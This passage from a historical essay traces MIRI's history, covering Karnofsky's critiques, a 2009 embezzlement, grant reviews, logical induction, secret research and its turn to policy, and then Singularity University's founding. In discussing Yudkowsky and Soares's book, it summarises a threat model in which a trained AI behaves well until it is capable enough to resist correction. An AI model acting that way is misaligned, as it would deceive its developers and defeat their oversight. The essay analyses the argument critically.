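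Muehlhauser answered that the case for the Institute required much less than Karnofsky supposed. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks but won't necessarily do what we like, and that research can improve the odds but may take a long time, so people should start now. This argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump to superintelligence. Muehlhauser added that the proposed research team would not commit to one approach regardless of events, because part of its job was to judge which work would still be useful later.

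Karnofsky agreed that his objection was weaker against this broader mission, but thought it called for a better organisation. Donors can judge a team with a narrow technical task by whether it completes it. If a team offers to reduce the risk from AI in whatever way seems best, donors have to trust that it is exceptionally good.

### The theft and other doubts about the organisation

Karnofsky assessed the Institute unfavourably. Given the importance of its claims, he expected it to have won more impressive endorsements. Supporters named Thiel and Kurzweil, but after watching them speak at Summits, Karnofsky suspected that they disagreed with the Institute. Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to rely on openness and strong institutions for safety. The Institute published little research for its size, while its main staff taught rationality and wrote for the public.

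The Institute's people also seemed to believe that they were unusually rational. Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them, and disagreed with very little. But he didn't think they showed that their author was rational, any more than good essays about basketball show that the writer can play. He wanted the Institute to test that belief by trying to achieve something outsiders could recognise, such as a successful commercial product.

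Muehlhauser conceded much of this. He wrote that the staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality, and that as far as he knew the Institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements. He defended the years of outreach by saying that a research team needed a few million dollars a year and mathematicians who cared about the problem, and that the Institute had lacked both.

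Karnofsky also brought up a theft from the Institute. In November 2009 Amy Willey Labenz, who had joined as an intern two months earlier, noticed discrepancies in the accounts. A former contractor had embezzled $118,803, about 22% of that year's budget of $541,080. The contractor's job had required access to the money, and the Institute's controls on that access were too weak. The Institute went to court and eventually recovered some of the money.

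The Institute made Willey Labenz its chief compliance officer that December and chief operating officer the following April. It consolidated its bank accounts and had three or four people check them regularly. In 2012 it still had no independent audit. Muehlhauser said it first had to hire a bookkeeper to put the records in order, and invited worried donors to pay for an audit.

Karnofsky thought that such a large theft from such a small organisation showed a major failure of hiring or controls, and that the Institute had never explained it properly in public. But the Institute had told its donors and reported the loss on its tax return, after its board discussed the likely embarrassment. One participant later explained that people who steal from charities often steal from several before one is willing to report them. Muehlhauser knew of another charity that had lost more and told nobody.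 It is therefore hard to say whether the Institute was unusually careless, because other charities' losses often go unreported.

Karnofsky advised donors to withhold their money for now. They could put it into a fund reserved for reducing existential risk, which would give the Institute a reason to improve. He did not want the Institute to lose all its funding, and he had a good impression of its new leaders.

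In the replies to *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser disagreed about this advice. Yudkowsky wrote that the recent improvements could not have happened without more funding than in earlier years. Muehlhauser objected that many of them had cost very little and came straight out of a beginner's guide to running nonprofits. When he became executive director and phoned the Institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice before. Yudkowsky then explained that he had known he could not run the organisation, that the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either, and that donations had kept it going until it found Muehlhauser. His explanation gives a reason to be glad of the early donors, but it also means that their money had not bought competent management for about ten years.

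### The review of 2016

By 2016 Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, and his view of AI risk had changed more than his view of MIRI. In 2012 he had called reducing existential risk in general a fairly promising area for donors. Open Philanthropy now considered the risks from advanced AI an outstanding cause, and acknowledged that conversations with MIRI had contributed to its decision to look into them. It also praised MIRI for describing in depth the problem of giving an AI the right values as early as 2001, when very few others paid attention to it.

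Before deciding on a grant, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four dealt with how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check, and one with how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. MIRI favoured work by newer staff in its selection, at the request of Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know what additional researchers would contribute.

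Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, divided up the four written papers so that two of them read each one. Amodei had already taken part in Karnofsky's talks with Tallinn and read the draft of Karnofsky's 2012 post. Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result and wanted it kept confidential, so it presented the work to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk. Dewey spent about 100 further hours trying to understand MIRI's research plans. The staff and advisers then discussed everything for a day.

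The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for one paper that they thought few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy summed up the advisers' impression of the total output as roughly what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that the research had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other work it could fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. Karnofsky had earlier raised a broader form of this worry when he compared the work to designing Facebook too early.

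MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions than they had time for, whether or not the research was going well. If that is true, the reviewers' reaction is weaker evidence about the research than it seems. But then MIRI also had no quick test of its work that it expected to pass, and Karnofsky had made much the same complaint in 2012. Christiano, who had thought about these problems the longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. Open Philanthropy took this as a sign that he might understand something the others had missed.

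Open Philanthropy was also concerned that MIRI had little contact with universities and hardly any practical experience of machine learning. It believed that MIRI's undiplomatic way of talking about the problem had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of it, or afraid to be associated with it.

Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI money because its work could be very valuable if the assessment was wrong, and ordinary funders were unlikely to pay for it. MIRI also brought new people into a field that had very few, and Open Philanthropy thought some researchers should share MIRI's unusual pessimism about standard approaches. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for the great deal of time they had spent on the review. Finally, MIRI had already done some good that nobody would have predicted, such as helping to start CFAR, and might do so again.

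Open Philanthropy thought any grant from nothing to $1.5 million a year was defensible, the upper figure being the amount at which MIRI would stop prioritising fundraising and hire as fast as it could. It chose $500,000 as the best signal of its attitude. It expected to give similar amounts to its stronger academic grantees, but it did not think MIRI's research alone was worth as much as theirs.

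Open Philanthropy also said that two years later it would probably want to see a stronger case for the research, good results in machine learning or some other new benefit. The larger grant, announced in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), came after only one year. It was worth $1.25 million a year, not far below the maximum that Open Philanthropy had turned down in 2016. By then MIRI had published the fifth result, a theory called logical induction, which the reviewers had not been able to read as a finished paper.

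A smaller grant was in line with one of the reasons given in 2016, that MIRI could bring more people into the field. According to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2018), it funded stipends so that programmers could leave their jobs and retrain for AI safety work. A committee of effective altruists handled the grant described in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019). Open Philanthropy's view of the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI had changed little.

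## From mathematical research to a campaign to stop superintelligence

MIRI began its mathematical research in 2013 and added secret engineering work in 2017. In 2020, the year it received its largest grant from Open Philanthropy, it gave up on the project it had been most excited about. By 2023 it had put most of its hope in persuading governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

### What the mathematics asked

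MIRI published its first research agenda, "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests", in 2014. In the introduction, excerpted in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, MIRI argued that people could already do theoretical work that would make a smarter-than-human system easier to align later. It did not expect this work to produce a design for such a system. Yudkowsky compared the situation to trying to land on the Moon before anyone had discovered calculus or Newton's mechanics, when people would lack the concepts to discuss the rocket's course usefully.

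Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director in 2015, called the aim "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, he gave the example of subtracting infinity from both sides of the equation "8 plus infinity equals infinity". The best mathematicians of 1700 could not have explained coherently what happens, but a student today can, because Georg Cantor and others have since developed better concepts.

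Much of the agenda came down to three questions.

The first was how an agent can reason about itself. Textbook models put the agent outside its world, as a chess program is outside the board. A real machine is part of the world and smaller than it. Suppose a program can work out from its own code that it will turn left. To choose sensibly, it still has to compare turning left with turning right, even though turning right is logically impossible given its code.

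The second problem was how an agent can trust a successor. An AI that designs a cleverer AI cannot check its every decision in advance, because that would require being just as clever. It needs a general reason for trust, such as "whatever my successor proves to be safe is safe". But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that if a system can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true", it can already prove P. A system that could prove this statement for every P could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. So an AI that relied on proof could fully trust only a successor with weaker rules of proof than its own, and each generation would have to be weaker than the last. In 2018 Soares wrote that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of this problem, and that a paper would be out soon, or at least eventually.

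The third was how an agent can be uncertain about logic, and here MIRI got its best-known result.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts from a gap in probability theory, which deals well with a coin that has landed out of sight but badly with the 87,653rd digit of π, which anyone could in principle calculate. Someone who hasn't done the calculation should say there is about a 10% chance that the digit is a 7, but the theory does not allow that answer. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit really is a 7, that fact is provable, and in formal logic any statement implies a provable one. So "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. An AI would have the same problem whenever it had to guess what another program, or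 a later version of itself, would do.

MIRI's *New paper* (2016) explained how the solution came about. MIRI had fairly simple methods for noticing logical patterns, for instance that a program cannot output both 3 and 4. It had others for noticing statistical patterns, for instance that the digits of π look random. The two kinds of method turned out to be incompatible. Scott Garrabrant tried to get both abilities at once and arrived at a market. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Stuff That’s Happened*, described its wares as "mathematical truth futures". It works roughly like this:

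1. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The day's price is the reasoner's probability, so 30 cents means 30%.
2. A theorem prover in the background slowly publishes proofs.
3. Traders, which are computer programs, buy and sell at the day's prices. They must be reasonably fast, in that their running time on day *n* may grow only as a fixed power of *n*.
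4. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited, given what the theorem prover has shown so far.

A reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit is a "logical inductor".

This one condition rules out many kinds of bad reasoning. If the price of a statement swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at 40 and sell it at 60, never risking more than 40 cents. So prices must eventually settle. If the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" stayed near 5 cents, a trader who bought one share for each of a thousand different digits would pay $50 and collect about $100. So the price must approach 10 cents, unless some fast method can predict the digits.

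The team also proved that a computer can find such prices. The computer lists all the fast traders and admits one more each day. It limits what each can lose, and pools them in a fund that gives smaller stakes to traders further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the fund can gain almost nothing that day, whatever turns out to be true. The limit is 50 cents on the first day, 25 on the second, and so on. Such prices exist because traders have to respond smoothly to price changes. If the fund would buy a share, the computer can raise the price until the fund no longer would, or until the price reaches $1 and buying cannot make a profit. Doing this for many shares at once requires a fixed-point theorem. The daily limits add up to less than $1, so the fund never makes more than that. No trader can win without limit, because the fund has a fixed stake in every trader and can lose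 only a limited amount on the others, so it would then win without limit too.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, listed twelve features of good reasoning about logic, many of them proposed by earlier philosophers and mathematicians. They had designed for only two, that a computer can calculate the probabilities and that no fast trader can exploit them, and the other ten followed. For instance, if a mathematician's conjectures keep turning out to be true, a logical inductor starts giving them high probabilities long before it can check them. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, without running into the paradoxes of self-reference. This partly answers the question about successors, but it covers only their beliefs, not whether they would keep the same goals.

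Nobody could build a product with this algorithm, because it finds its prices by brute-force search against an ever-growing crowd of traders and cannot decide which questions are worth thinking about. Its good properties appear only after an unknown and possibly enormous time. A better algorithm would not fully solve that problem, because no program can calculate how long to wait before every provable statement has a high price. If one could, you could wait that long, check the price and learn whether the statement has a proof, which no program can do for all statements. The team called the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

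MIRI hoped logical induction would be useful as theory. Critch, who co-wrote the paper, pointed out in his slides *Logical Induction* that game theory and much of economics assume agents who already know every logical consequence of their beliefs. An AI that learned what people want by watching them would make a similar mistake. It might see someone blunder and lose a chess game, and conclude that the person wanted to lose.

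### The engineering turn of 2017

Soares had been scoring MIRI's progress by area, from 1 for "limited" to 5 for "sizable", and MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) published the results:

| Area | 2015 | 2016 | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about logic, and learning by an agent inside its world | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trust in a successor | 3 | 4 | 1 |
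| Tolerance of the designers' errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Specifying what the AI should value | 1 | 2 | 1 |

An insider gave these marks to the largest result in each area, so they do not measure usefulness. Even so, MIRI scored lowest in the two areas closest to its long-standing worry about an AI with the wrong goals.

The same update announced a change of plan. Senior staff now thought AGI might come sooner. They cited the money and talent flowing into AI, the companies openly aiming at AGI, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had gone from losing to weak professional Go players to dominating the best in a few months. MIRI thought AlphaGo had needed no major new idea, which suggested that existing methods needed fewer new ideas to reach human ability in other areas. The shift was moderate, and MIRI's combined estimate was still a medium-to-high probability of no AGI by 2035.

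Alongside its mathematical research, MIRI started building software to test its ideas. It planned to hire about ten research staff over two years, most of them software engineers (MIRI, 2017). In the summer of 2017 it ran trials in which participants trained as research engineers, according to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018). Previously, MIRI had only known how to speed up its research with a rare type of mathematician. Good engineers could do the new work, which removed a serious limit on MIRI's growth.

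The main ambition was to replace gradient descent, the method behind modern machine learning. Gradient descent adjusts a program's numerical settings a little at a time to improve its answers, so nobody writes the resulting program directly and people may not understand it. MIRI wanted an equally general method that people could understand from the start. Its engineers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematically minded programmers.

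This was an odd response to shorter timelines. MIRI had just argued that if AGI came soon, it would probably resemble existing machine learning, yet MIRI was now pursuing a foundation that did not. Soares argued that an AGI built on principles like those of existing systems would be too opaque to align, however much its reliability improved. If he was right, only a new foundation could help, but it would have to be ready in time and the AI companies would have to adopt it.

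### Research that nobody outside could read

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its results would be "nondisclosed-by-default". They would stay inside MIRI unless someone decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

The main worry was that an insight into aligning AI might also help people build it faster. Soares illustrated this with interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so the user knows how large the error can be. It makes computers safer to rely on but no faster. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of methods that can. MIRI could not tell in advance which its own results would resemble.

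The worry also led Soares and other researchers to avoid ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats where nobody would publish anything. Writing for outsiders also took time, and MIRI was in a hurry. Soares thought outsiders would lose little, because practising AI researchers did not use logical induction and, in his view, were not supposed to.

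He acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge recruits, get criticism from other scientists, help researchers elsewhere and persuade donors. It could accept these drawbacks because money had become less scarce. Jessica Taylor, whose account of secrecy inside MIRI came up earlier, described a further drawback for the staff.

One of his arguments undermines his own position. He compared MIRI's unfinished ideas to the notes of Michael Faraday, who understood electricity and magnetism by intuition, and said the world could wait for someone like James Clerk Maxwell to reduce them to a few equations. But Maxwell did this by reading Faraday's work, so under MIRI's policy a future Maxwell would have to be on its staff or among the few people it chose to tell.

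### "Largely failed"

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Progress was too slow given how soon they expected AGI. He did not know whether the team had carried out the idea badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

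Outsiders cannot settle that question either, because MIRI never published the technical details. MIRI's budget was $1.75 million in 2016, and it expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, partly because it moved staff out of Berkeley during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some researchers left, and others tried to rescue parts of the project.

The older mathematical work continued. Garrabrant published "Cartesian frames", a theory of agency that does not assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed "infra-Bayesianism" for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth. MIRI warned that this public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

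MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most alignment proposals they had seen, and said so publicly over the next two years. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. On 1 April 2022 he published a half-joking post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity die with dignity, and that June he published a long list of reasons to expect disaster. MIRI argued that existing knowledge of alignment fell vastly short of what was needed, and that most of the field worked on other problems or assumed away the hard part. It thought people should not give up, but should not comfort themselves with optimistic assumptions either, and that any breakthrough would probably come from an unexpected direction.

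### Turning to governments and the public

In January 2024 MIRI announced that during 2023 it had changed its priorities, putting policy and communication ahead of research. Its main aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of careless or malicious hands.

Until recently MIRI had thought such an agreement even less likely than a technical solution. It changed its mind because it had lost hope in technical work and because the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. OpenAI's ChatGPT had made powerful AI visible to everyone, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a forum at the US Senate, the majority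 leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

Yudkowsky had made the case most bluntly in *Time* magazine in March 2023, a week after other campaigners called for a six-month pause on the largest AI systems. He thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He also wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, which drew most of the criticism. He later explained that he meant that states should enforce a treaty this way, and that he was not encouraging individuals to commit violence. According to MIRI, the article was *Time*'s most visited page for a week.

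MIRI proposed an "off switch" as the second-best option if a moratorium could not be achieved. Governments would prepare the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided they had to. This would be a smaller commitment for politicians who are unsure about the danger, since they would not have to stop anything yet.

Yudkowsky and Soares thought people should use a halt to make humans cleverer, for instance by copying human brains into computers, and then leave alignment to those cleverer humans. They thought humans at their existing level of intelligence should not attempt it at all. Vinge had proposed amplifying human intelligence thirty years earlier. In the discussion under the announcement, one reader replied that uploading a mind seemed many decades away and dangerous AI perhaps only a few years. If so, the halt would have to last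 for decades.

Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the new priorities. In a footnote to the announcement, Lisa Thiergart wrote that research was still MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. She expected that giving regulators and AI companies well-tested technical arguments would achieve more than making philosophical arguments to the public, and she doubted that substantial regulation would come within one to three years. Bourgon thought policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but considered every other plan he knew of even less likely to work.

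### The book and the draft agreement

In 2024 MIRI expanded its communications team and set up a technical AI governance group, which studies how governments could limit AI and check that other governments do the same. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow a modern AI rather than build it piece by piece, so the engineers know how they trained it but not what goals it has developed. Training rewards behaviour, and a system can behave well for reasons that would make it act differently once it is more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, as Soares had in 2018. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans invented ice cream and birth control. They also repeat Yudkowsky's older argument that a superintelligence with slightly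 wrong goals would leave no room for people, and that nobody would get a second try. They conclude that all countries should stop trying to build one.

The comparison with evolution is good evidence that training can produce goals that nobody intended. It is weaker evidence that training nearly always will, because developers, unlike evolution, can inspect their results and change their methods when they notice a problem. Those who make the comparison reply that such corrections work on systems too weak to resist them, and that the first system able to resist is the one that matters. The argument therefore depends a good deal on how different that system is from earlier ones, which Yudkowsky and Hanson also debated in 2008.

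The book reached *The New York Times* bestseller list. In *The Guardian*, David Shariatmadari found it clear but its conclusions hard to accept. Adam Becker was hostile in *The Atlantic*, complaining that the authors had no real scientific case. In *Asterisk*, Clara Collier accepted that AI could be dangerous but thought the authors had hardly defended the sudden jump in ability that their argument seems to need. Her objection is the most damaging, because a reader can share the authors' fears and still think people could learn from earlier, weaker systems.

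Later in 2025 MIRI's governance group published a draft of the agreement it wanted. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited how much computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and members would stop research that led towards superintelligence. Members would not trust one another, so they would track the specialised chips that AI needs and check how each country used them. People could keep using existing AI systems.

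A limit on computing power alone would gradually stop working. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, after five years the same limit would permit a system that had previously needed 32 times as much computing power. The draft therefore has to restrict research too, which is harder for inspectors to monitor than the number of chips. The group acknowledged that progress in AI could make its terms inadequate and that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

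### MIRI's verdict on itself

MIRI now introduces itself by admitting that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency". It believes that nobody is on course to solve alignment before the leading companies build smarter-than-human AI, and that the default outcome is human extinction.

The admission is hard to dispute as a judgement on MIRI's research plans. MIRI set out to understand alignment before AI became dangerous, and its leaders abandoned their main attempt after less than four years. But the failure is much weaker evidence for the warning. Of the three explanations Soares gave in 2020, only the difficulty of the subject would suggest that other people will fail too. The project was also unlikely to succeed from the start. If its chance of failing was, say, 95% assuming alignment is extremely hard and 80% assuming alignment is manageable by other methods, then the failure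 should move someone who began undecided between the two from 50% to about 54% in favour of "extremely hard".

MIRI could have chosen a poor method and still have been right that trained systems may acquire dangerous goals, so the failure does not count against the warning either. People have to judge that claim by studying such systems.

This history bears on how far to trust MIRI's confidence. In November 2018 Soares wrote of the new research that "none of us expect this research to die soon", but about two years later he declared it largely a failure. He and his colleagues knew that project in detail, but nobody has yet seen a superintelligence. It seems reasonable to give less weight to how certain they sound about extinction and more to the separate steps of their argument.

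MIRI's case for a halt may not need that certainty. The statement that calls extinction the default outcome also calls it "a live possibility" and says that stopping is the only reasonable response. Someone who puts the risk at 10% might agree, if a halt could work with acceptable downsides. Someone much more worried might still oppose a halt if they expected it to fail and leave the least careful developers in the lead.

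## How Singularity University was founded and what it taught

The founders of Singularity University wanted to help people develop AI and other fast-moving technologies and put them to good use, whereas MIRI ended up asking governments to halt the most powerful kind of AI. The idea for the university came from Peter Diamandis, who had trained as a doctor and then became known for promoting private space travel. He read Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* while trekking in Chile and, according to Singularity University's *Who founded Singularity?*, pitched a new university to Kurzweil over dinner. He thought existing education could not prepare leaders for technology that changed so quickly.

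### From a dinner to a NASA laboratory

Unreasonable Group's *Singularity University* dates the proposal to April 2007. An exploratory meeting followed in November, according to an early SU FAQ preserved in a footnote to Wikipedia's *Singularity University*. The founding meeting took place on 20 September 2008 at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley.

The organisers asked everyone there to keep quiet until SU made a public announcement. An IBM researcher, Dharmendra Modha, wrote a short post about the meeting the next day. It soon disappeared from his site, but somebody had already copied it. The technology blog Rough Type then published a group photograph and the names of the speakers, who included Kurzweil, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle and Google's co-founder Larry Page. *SU General Briefing* (Ismail, 2012), a set of slides by SU's first executive director, Salim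 Ismail, includes Page's remarks. Page asked whether people were working on something that could change the world, and guessed that 99.99999% of them would have to say no, which, taken literally, left fewer than 700 people worldwide. He thought somebody should train more people to do such work.

Kurzweil announced the university on 3 February 2009 at the TED conference in California. Scientific American's *Singularity University* identified him as chancellor and suggested that the $25,000 fee suited the world leaders and chief executives the founders hoped to attract.

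### What the founders and sponsors contributed

Diamandis supplied both the idea and the format. He had helped found the International Space University, which ran an intensive nine-week summer course on all aspects of space exploration, and SU copied that course closely. Two of the space university's leaders, Robert Richards and Michael Simpson, also helped found SU. Diamandis also ran the X Prize Foundation, which had paid $10 million in 2004 to a team that sent a private spacecraft 100 kilometres up, and he liked to set people very large targets. Kurzweil provided the theory, the name and many of the opening lectures. But in *Merely Human?*, a long *New York Times* article of June 2010, Vance described Kurzweil as mostly a figurehead and Diamandis as the person who steered the institution.

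NASA's role in SU was smaller than it first appeared. In its launch announcement, NASA (2009) named Pete Worden, the director of Ames, as one of SU's founders. It later clarified that Worden had hosted the founding meeting and that he and his colleagues had offered advice, but that no NASA employee helped to run SU or had a financial interest in it. SU leased its rooms from NASA, though NASA staff could lecture there. SU probably benefited more from its association with NASA than from the building. Robin Tedder, an investor who took a $15,000 executive course in 2010, told Vance that he had looked at the people involved and decided SU was "the real deal".

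Google was the first "corporate founder", according to the launch release, *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus* (SpaceRef, 2009). By June 2010 Google had given more than $250,000, and some of its earliest employees had given $100,000 each. The investment firm ePlanet Ventures was another corporate founder, and Diamandis named twelve individual "associate founders" in *Founding of the Singularity University* (HuffPost, 2009). The Taipei Times (2009) put SU's funding at more than $2 million by the end of its first summer. On these figures, Google's money was probably a small part of the total at first, and rich individuals mattered more. Nokia, Autodesk and the biotechnology company Genentech joined later, and Google eventually ended its support.

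### The first summer

Forty students came to Ames for nine weeks in 2009. Each student or a sponsor paid the $25,000, although many got some help from scholarships. Ismail said at the time that he had more than 1,200 applications, while Vance later put the number at over 1,600, so SU accepted about one applicant in 30 or 40. It looked for people who were at the top of their field academically, had already led or started something, and cared about global problems. Their average age was 31, about a third were women, and half came from outside the United States. Pae reported at the launch, in *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems*, that Diamandis expected about 120 students a year, but the second class had 80.

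Students first heard introductory lectures on all ten subjects, which ranged from nanotechnology and medicine to law and finance. They then studied some areas in more depth, and finally worked on projects in four teams of ten. More than 100 people taught or spoke without pay, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, the physicist George Smoot and the Institute's patron Peter Thiel. On one day, students covered the origins of the internet, nanotechnology and the dangers of space travel within four hours. Terdiman reports in *At Singularity U., Brains Meet the Future* that two of them independently compared it to drinking from a fire hose.

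An afternoon was too short to learn a subject such as nanotechnology, and Diamandis described SU as a complement to universities such as MIT and Stanford. Students seem to have valued seeing how fields they had studied separately might combine, for example computing and the design of drugs for a particular patient. They also seem to have valued meeting one another and the investors.

Every team had the same assignment, called "ten to the ninth plus", to design something that could improve the lives of a billion people within ten years. To reach that many people, a product that started with one user would have to double its users every four months for the whole decade. The target favours ideas that can spread cheaply, such as software, over those that need new roads, trained staff or long negotiations with governments.

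### What became of the projects

Singularity University (2009) announced the four teams' projects in August. One Global Voice was a set of tools for building mobile-phone services in poor countries, and Xidar was a communication system for disasters. Acasa would 3D-print houses by squeezing out concrete in layers. The fourth team proposed Gettaround, later spelled Getaround, a marketplace where people could rent out their cars.

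Getaround was the most polished. Members would use an iPhone app to find a nearby car and start it through a cheap kit the owner had installed. The team reasoned that cars stand idle most of the time, so sharing them would save money and energy. It hoped to spread the service to developing countries. The *Taipei Times* found it unclear how this would change the lives of billions.

Getaround won a prominent start-up competition in 2011, expanded across the United States and Europe, and became a public company in 2022, but it was still losing money. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2024 was $22.4 million, down from $23.8 million a year earlier, mainly because it had suspended its service in New York, according to PYMNTS's *Carsharing Marketplaces Getaround and HyreCar Wind Down US Operations*. Getaround (2025) announced in February 2025 that it would close its American business and continue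 in Europe. Its service had reached drivers in rich countries, but far fewer than a billion people.

Matternet came out of the 2011 class, whose teams worked on problems of "the next billion people". Its leader, Andreas Raptopoulos, proposed a network of small drones that would carry medicine to places with no passable road in the rainy season. At graduation he said the drones could carry 2 kilograms about 10 kilometres, according to UAS Vision's *Drug Delivery by Quad-copter*. An SU teacher confirmed in Robohub's *Matternet launches drone delivery platform* (2015) that the company began as a student project.

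Matternet's website lists drone trials in Haiti in 2012, in Bhutan and Papua New Guinea in 2014, and in Malawi in 2016, where the aim was to get infants' HIV tests to a laboratory sooner. Regular services began in 2017 between hospitals in Lugano, Switzerland, and the company later flew medical samples in North Carolina with UPS. In 2022 its aircraft became the first delivery drone to have its design certified by the American aviation regulator. The website's list leaves out two crashes in Switzerland in 2019, which grounded the Swiss flights for months. In 2025 Matternet announced a trial with a chain of chicken restaurants, and in 2026 it began flights for the National Health Service in central London.

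The technology worked, but it mostly served customers who already had good roads. A clinic in Papua New Guinea needed the service more, but hospitals in rich countries could pay for regular flights, and regulators there could approve them.

These two did better than most. By Ismail's count, student projects produced four start-ups in 2009, ten in 2010 and eleven in 2011. Acasa was still looking for money in 2010, and in 2012 SU described Acasa's next step as turning a proof of concept into a business. Even with the successes, it is hard to tell how much SU added, because it chose people who had already started things. RelayRides (now Turo) began renting out private cars at about the same time without SU's help.

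### What students heard about AI

AI, robotics and "cognitive computing" together made up one of the ten original subjects. The 2012 summer programme again combined AI with robotics, as one of twelve tracks. Neil Jacobstein, who had run an AI company, and Dan Barry, a former astronaut with a robotics business, led the track.

The best descriptions of the teaching come from visitors to the short executive courses. In 2010 Barry explained how cheap robots were becoming and described one at his home that could meet a delivery person, pay, and bring in a pizza. It succeeded about a third of the time. The Mail & Guardian's *Meet the people who are building our future* (2012) reports that Kurzweil, appearing as a hologram, praised Watson, the IBM program that had beaten the champions of a television quiz. He said that Watson recognised patterns as people do but, unlike them, could read all of Wikipedia.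 Sebastian Thrun, then at Google, predicted that within five to twenty years AI would be able to do whatever humans can, and that most jobs would disappear.

Speakers did talk about danger. Barry showed military robots and flying drones, and argued that armies would have to let these machines act on their own because humans would be too slow to control them. "And where does that end?" he asked. "Terminator." The geneticist Craig Venter pointed out that the Ebola virus has a very small genome, which somebody might one day build at home. But Simon Levene, a British investor on the course, thought that the ethical and regulatory problems were "just being glossed over". He trusted neither the market nor governments to deal with them.

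These were mostly warnings about weapons and misuse. None of the visitors mentions hearing the Institute's central worry, that a superintelligence might have slightly wrong goals. The twelve tracks included one on policy, law and ethics, under a futurist who worked with the FBI, but none on how to control an advanced AI. Individual lecturers may have covered the question, and students almost certainly discussed it, but it was still a minor subject at an organisation named after the Singularity. When Vance's article dwelt on immortality and the Singularity, Ismail replied in *The New York Times explained* (2010) that SU's core goal was to apply accelerating technology to global problems.

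### Thirty steps

All the subjects had one lesson in common, that people expect change to continue in a straight line when it may be doubling. Kurzweil liked to explain it by counting steps. If you take thirty steps of one metre, you cover 30 metres. If the first metre doubles thirty times, you cover 2³⁰ metres, about 1.07 billion, which is nearly three times the distance to the Moon. In general, something that starts at *x*₀ and doubles every period *T* has grown after time *t* to

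*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ · 2^(*t*/*T*).

Most of the growth comes late. After ten doublings you have gone about a kilometre, and after twenty about 1,000 kilometres. The thirtieth doubling adds as much distance as all the previous ones combined. In a 2013 talk at the Computer History Museum, the speaker attributed the error to evolution, saying that our brains learned to predict where an approaching animal would be in a moment, and that a straight line is good enough for that.

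Kurzweil told audiences around 2010 that computers had become a billion times better for their price since he was a student. That is thirty doublings in about 42 years, or one every seventeen months. By 2012, according to the *Mail & Guardian*, he was putting the improvement in the trillions, and an audience that had just been taught to think exponentially apparently did not object. A factor of a trillion needs ten more doublings, which should have taken another fourteen years at that rate, so either he or the reporter got the number wrong.

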